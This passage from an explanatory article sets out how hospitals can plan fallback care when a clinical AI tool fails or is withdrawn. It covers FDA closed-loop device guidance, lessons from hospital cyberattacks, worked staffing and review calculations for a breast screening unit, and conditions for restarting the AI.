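A preset level is not safe for everyone. A steady insulin rate may suit a patient whose glucose is stable but harm one whose glucose is already falling. FDA notes that safe measures differ between patient groups, settings and workflows. It asks manufacturers to consider how quickly users can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. It also asks them to verify that users can carry out the tasks the fallback requires.

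A device can also reach its limits even when every part is working. An infusion might run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without achieving its target, and FDA recommends that the device alert the user when this happens. Automatic control can also hide a patient's deterioration. If a patient is bleeding slowly, a system that keeps raising the dose of a blood pressure drug may prevent the low-pressure alarm from sounding. The rising dose is an important warning sign, so the user needs to see past doses as well as the current one.

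FDA's guidance isn't binding, but it recommends following IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop controllers. The standard covers alarms, logging and validation, among other things, and "shall" marks what a manufacturer must do to comply with the International Electrotechnical Commission's 2020 edition (IEC, 2020). The abstract from IEC (2007) lists neural networks among the controllers covered, so using AI does not by itself exempt a device from the standard. But FDA's guidance leaves specific advice on machine learning to discussions with individual manufacturers.

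### Why advisory AI rarely has a fallback mode

The standard applies to devices that control treatment, so it doesn't cover software that only advises a clinician. A closed-loop device continuously measures the effect of its actions, and many faults show up as a lost signal or a missed target. Software that marks a scan usually gets no such feedback, so although it can detect that it has crashed, it often can't detect that its answer is wrong.

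Hospitals may also overlook the need for a fallback for advisory AI because clinicians did the task before the software arrived. Relying on them to do it again is reasonable in the first few months, but a few years later the department may employ fewer readers, newer staff may never have worked without the tool, and other software may depend on its output.

Yang and colleagues propose something closer to a fallback mode for AI agents that assemble evidence for cancer diagnosis. When one tool fails, the agent could switch to another that the hospital has already validated. The audit record should keep both the failed attempt and the route the agent took instead. This helps with failures that software can recognise, such as a timeout or an unreadable file, but hospital staff have to provide the fallback when a tool gives a wrong answer in the usual format.

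### What hospitals do when their computers fail

Hospitals have more experience of losing entire computer systems. Siochi, Balter and colleagues (2025), in *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, advise radiology and radiotherapy departments on keeping care going through a cyberattack. (AAPM is the American Association of Physicists in Medicine.) They divide the plan into four parts:

- Prevention means identifying the essential work and reducing the threats to it.
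- Preparation means designing other ways to do that work, then testing and rehearsing them.
- Response means managing the crisis, assessing the damage and ranking patients by urgency.
- Recovery means restoring systems and reconstructing lost data.

Siochi and colleagues discuss only cyberattacks in detail, but they expect the same planning to help with software bugs and IT mistakes. In one such mistake, on 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, including in hospitals. The US government's SAFER guides, a set of self-assessment checklists for electronic health records, include one on contingency planning.

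Four attacks that Siochi and colleagues describe show how staff improvised:

| Organisation | What staff lost | How care continued | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Vermont Medical Center, 2020 | Patient records, phones, email, the image archive and patients' contact details | Staff sent some radiotherapy patients to other sites, delayed others and treated some simple cases offline | A temporary radiotherapy system within 2 weeks, patient records after about a month, image viewing after 40 days |
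| Yale New Haven Health | Radiotherapy plans stored in a supplier's cloud | Staff treated the patients most at risk from delay using local files, or sent them to another hospital | More than a week to regain access to the plans |
| Provision Center for Proton Therapy | Desktop computers, phones, planning and record systems | Staff ran the proton machines on their own, kept paper charts and watched patients through personal webcams | 40 patients a day by the Friday after a Monday attack |
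| A hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's referral network, 2020 | Its network connection | Radiologists read images at the scanner, wrote reports on paper and saved images on discs | Staff later entered the images and reports into the usual systems |

Yale's case is the most relevant to AI that runs in a supplier's cloud. The intruder got into the supplier's system, and the supplier cut off access to stop malware from spreading to its customers. Attacks on that supplier affected more than 40 health systems. A supplier could withdraw a faulty AI model just as suddenly from every hospital that uses it. Siochi and colleagues recommend partnerships with nearby clinics that have similar equipment. For an AI outage, at least one partner should not depend on the same AI, because partners that do will be short of readers on the same day.

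The workarounds had their own risks. Operating a radiotherapy machine offline can bypass some of its automatic safety checks, so Vermont used checklists and required a physicist at the machine. Provision staff asked patients to consent to treatment without the usual interlocks. These accounts describe what staff managed to do, but they do not compare fallback methods.

Suspending one AI tool is easier in some respects than coping with a network outage, because phones, records and images are still available and radiologists elsewhere can read remotely. But the tool may have been giving wrong answers for weeks before it was suspended, so the hospital has to review earlier cases while continuing care without it.

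### The fallback procedure in order

The following table applies these lessons to the invented chest X-ray tool. "Used in downtime" means hospitals did something similar after a cyberattack, and "by analogy" means the step comes from advice on other technology. None of the sources tested these steps with a clinical AI, and the reviews by Strong's and Jackson's groups reported no study of the whole sequence.

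| Step | In the chest X-ray department | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Announce | The senior emergency doctor tells everyone on shift that the tool is off, since when, why, and what to do instead | By analogy with closed-loop devices |
| 2. Remove or label AI output | The viewer shows "AI not used" on new images and "under review" beside results from the suspect period | By analogy with closed-loop devices, which show their current mode |
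| 3. Switch to the named manual method | The emergency doctor records an answer for every image. The on-call radiologist reads each "yes" or "unsure" within 30 minutes | Used in downtime |
| 4. Rank patients by urgency | Unstable patients come first, then "yes" answers, "unsure" answers, other patients about to leave, and everyone else | Used in downtime |
| 5. Add staff | The head of imaging calls in a reserve radiologist if five images have waited longer than 30 minutes | Reasoned from workload |
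| 6. Record decisions | Each entry gives the time, the reader and the words "without AI" | Used in downtime |

Hiding the AI's marks doesn't remove all its output. Someone may have copied a result into a discharge letter, and the AI may already have reordered the radiologist's queue. The department should reset the queue by clinical urgency and time of arrival. It should also keep the old results in the record, because they help explain why doctors acted as they did, but label them so that the next doctor to open the record doesn't trust them.

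Once working with the AI has become normal, staff can't follow an instruction to "return to normal practice". The plan should name the method for working without the AI and the people who can carry it out, ideally those who have passed the drill with the AI switched off.

Siochi and colleagues suggest ranking each patient's priority from one to three during ordinary care, so that staff can produce a list as soon as systems fail. They also distinguish contingency care, which uses a different method but should give the same result, from crisis care, which increases the risk to patients. In a screening programme, replacing an AI second reader with a second radiologist would be contingency care. Dropping the second reading would be closer to crisis care, so a senior manager should have to approve it openly. Otherwise, a busy department could start skipping second readings without anyone deciding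 to.

### When a screening unit loses its AI second reader

Suppose a breast screening unit examines 300 women a day, and a radiologist and an AI each read every mammogram. If the AI goes out of service, a second radiologist has to take its place. At 60 readings an hour, the unit needs 5 extra radiologist-hours a day (300 ÷ 60). It has only 2, enough for 120 readings, so the backlog grows by 180 mammograms a day.

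After ten working days, 1,800 women are waiting for a second reading. At 120 a day, the last of them will wait another 15 working days. Three more reader-hours a day would stop the backlog from growing, but clearing it would take a further 30 reader-hours.

If the unit can't find those hours, it has to choose what to delay or leave out. Assume that 6 women in 1,000 have a cancer that two readings would find, and that the first radiologist misses one in ten of these cancers.

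| Choice over ten working days | Effect |
|---|---|
| Postpone screening for 180 women a day | Delays the discovery of about 11 cancers |
| Screen everyone and hold results until the second reading | Delays about one cancer, if women flagged by the first radiologist do not have to wait. Most other women wait longer for an all-clear |
| Screen everyone and drop the second reading for 180 women a day | Misses about one cancer until the woman develops symptoms or comes back for her next screening |

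Holding results is the best of these choices. The unit can give 120 women a second reading, and it should start with those whom the first radiologist flagged. If they are 5% of women, or 15 a day, their second readings take 15 minutes. Women with a clear first reading can then follow in order of arrival, and their letters should explain why the result is late.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumed pace. If tired radiologists were asked to read 90 images an hour, the backlog would grow by 120 a day instead of 180, but they would probably miss more cancers. The unit should therefore set a maximum pace in the plan. It could also calculate the shortfall before buying the AI, because a contract with another hospital's readers is much easier to arrange before an outage.

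### Finding patients already affected

If the AI gave wrong output before anyone noticed, the hospital has to review the patients from that period. The number is:

- Patients to review = patients per day × (days until detection + days from detection until staff stopped using the output)

Suppose the screening unit's AI stopped flagging cancers after an update, and staff took 14 working days to notice and another day to switch it off. That makes 4,500 women (300 a day for 15 days), and reviewing their cases would take 75 reader-hours. With 2 reader-hours a day, the review would take 38 working days and leave nobody to do second readings for new patients. The plan therefore needs separate staff for the review.

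About 27 of the 4,500 women would have a cancer that two good readings could find. If the first radiologist missed one in ten of those cancers, about three women would have been wrongly told they had no cancer.

When nobody knows exactly when the fault began, the safest starting point for the review is the last check the AI passed. If that was 40 working days before the unit switched the AI off, the review grows to 12,000 women and 200 reader-hours. Frequent checks therefore also shorten a later review.

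Rerunning the images through the previous software version could shorten the work. If the previous version flags 8% of the images that the new version cleared, radiologists can start with those 360, which take 6 hours to review. This works only if the new version caused the fault. If a change to the X-ray machines altered the images, both versions may make the same mistakes.

A random sample is a poor substitute. If there are three missed cancers among 4,500 women, a sample of 300 has only about a 19% chance of including any of them, so finding none would be little evidence that the remaining women had no missed cancers. As in a blinded audit, reviewers should not see the AI's result or the first radiologist's decision.

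#### Telling patients and reporting the incident

Siochi and colleagues recommend telling patients about a cyberattack because they will hear about it in the news anyway. If staff have to treat patients without the usual safety interlocks, they should explain both the risk of doing so and the risk of waiting for treatment.

Similar openness makes sense after an AI failure, although a mass letter about a possible missed cancer will frighten many healthy women. If the unit can finish its review within a few days, it could reasonably wait until it knows whose result has changed and then contact women individually. If the review will take 38 working days, it should write to everyone at the start, because a woman who finds a lump during those weeks may otherwise ignore it after her recent all-clear.

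In the United States, the law requires hospitals to notify both FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days when a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death. For a serious injury, they must generally notify the manufacturer within the same period. Some hospital AI is not regulated as a medical device, so these rules may not apply to it. The hospital should still tell the supplier promptly, because other hospitals may be using the same version.

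#### Preserving the evidence

Before anyone repairs or updates the software, the IT department should copy the input data, outputs, settings, software version and access records, because reinstalling the software could erase the only evidence of what went wrong. For closed-loop devices, FDA recommends logging changes of mode, clinicians' interventions, anything users enter, and whatever else investigators need to find the cause of a failure. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep logs for high-risk systems once those duties apply.

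An investigation can slow recovery. At Vermont, staff had to restore computers while a forensic investigation was still under way. If the hospital makes a complete copy of the affected system at the start, the supplier can work on a repair while investigators examine the system's original state.

### Conditions for return to service

A hospital with a growing backlog will be tempted to switch the AI back on as soon as the supplier says the fault is fixed. It should therefore put the conditions for restarting the AI in writing before any failure happens. The numbers below are invented for the screening unit.

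| Condition | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cause found | The supplier explains the fault and reproduces it, or the unit goes back to an earlier version that still passes its tests | Reasoned |
| Retest on local cases | The repaired version reads 200 stored mammograms with cancer and 800 without, plus any cancers found in the review. It does at least as well as the last good version | By analogy with tests after a cyberattack, and proposed for AI agents |
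| Complete records | Staff have entered the decisions they made during the fallback | Used in downtime, and by analogy with closed-loop devices |
| Limited restart | The AI reads mammograms from one site, 60 women a day for ten working days, while a second radiologist continues to read every image | Proposed for AI agents |
| Named approval | The head of imaging presents the results and the medical director signs | Reasoned |

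A restart that only clears the symptoms does not meet the first condition, because nobody knows whether the fault will return. Going back to an earlier version can be a good solution even before the supplier fully understands the fault, but the unit must test that version on recent images. A version that worked well last year may fail on images from a new machine.

The retest should cover the whole route from the X-ray machine to the radiologist's screen, because a repaired model's marks could still appear on the wrong patient's image. Siochi and colleagues recommend this kind of end-to-end test after any change that could affect data or calculations, including switching to a backup system and back.

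Yang and colleagues propose testing updates to an agent's medical knowledge against reference cases, comparing them with the previous version, releasing them to a small group first and setting criteria in advance for withdrawing them. These precautions also make sense for a repaired image-reading tool. If the tool is tested on 200 cancers and finds 90% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 86% to 94%, so a unit that looked only at the total could miss a small decline. Radiologists should also review each cancer that one version found and the other missed, because a repair may restore the missing marks but create a new weakness elsewhere.

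Complete records matter most for AI that follows patients over time. Suppose nurses write observations on paper for six hours while a deterioration model is off. If the model restarts before anyone enters those observations, it may give a patient a reassuring score based on old data. The closed-loop device in the FDA's example avoids a similar problem by requesting information about what happened while it was off.

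#### What a limited restart can detect

The limited restart covers 600 women, of whom only about four would have cancer. Four cancers are too few to measure sensitivity, but 600 mammograms are enough to check how often the AI flags one. If it normally flags 5%, the unit should expect about 30 flags, and three standard deviations on either side gives a range of 14 to 46. A version that flagged only 1% would produce about six flags, and its count would almost certainly fall below that range.

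The unit should stop the restart if the count leaves that range, or if AI results go missing or reach the wrong patient. The AI could flag a normal number of women but the wrong ones, so the limited restart cannot replace the retest on stored cancers.

During the limited restart, the unit still needs 5 reader-hours a day, because a radiologist still does the second reading for all 300 women. If only 2 hours are available, the backlog will grow by another 1,800 women over the ten days. The unit should therefore budget from the start for fallback staffing to last until final approval. Once the medical director has approved the AI, it can read the waiting images quickly, although radiologists will still have to settle any disagreements.

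The signed approval should state the software version, the sites and patients it covers, and the date of the next review. It should also describe for staff what went wrong and what has changed. For the first few weeks, the unit should track the AI's accuracy and both reliance rates, because some radiologists may distrust a tool they have seen fail and others may stop checking one that has been repaired.
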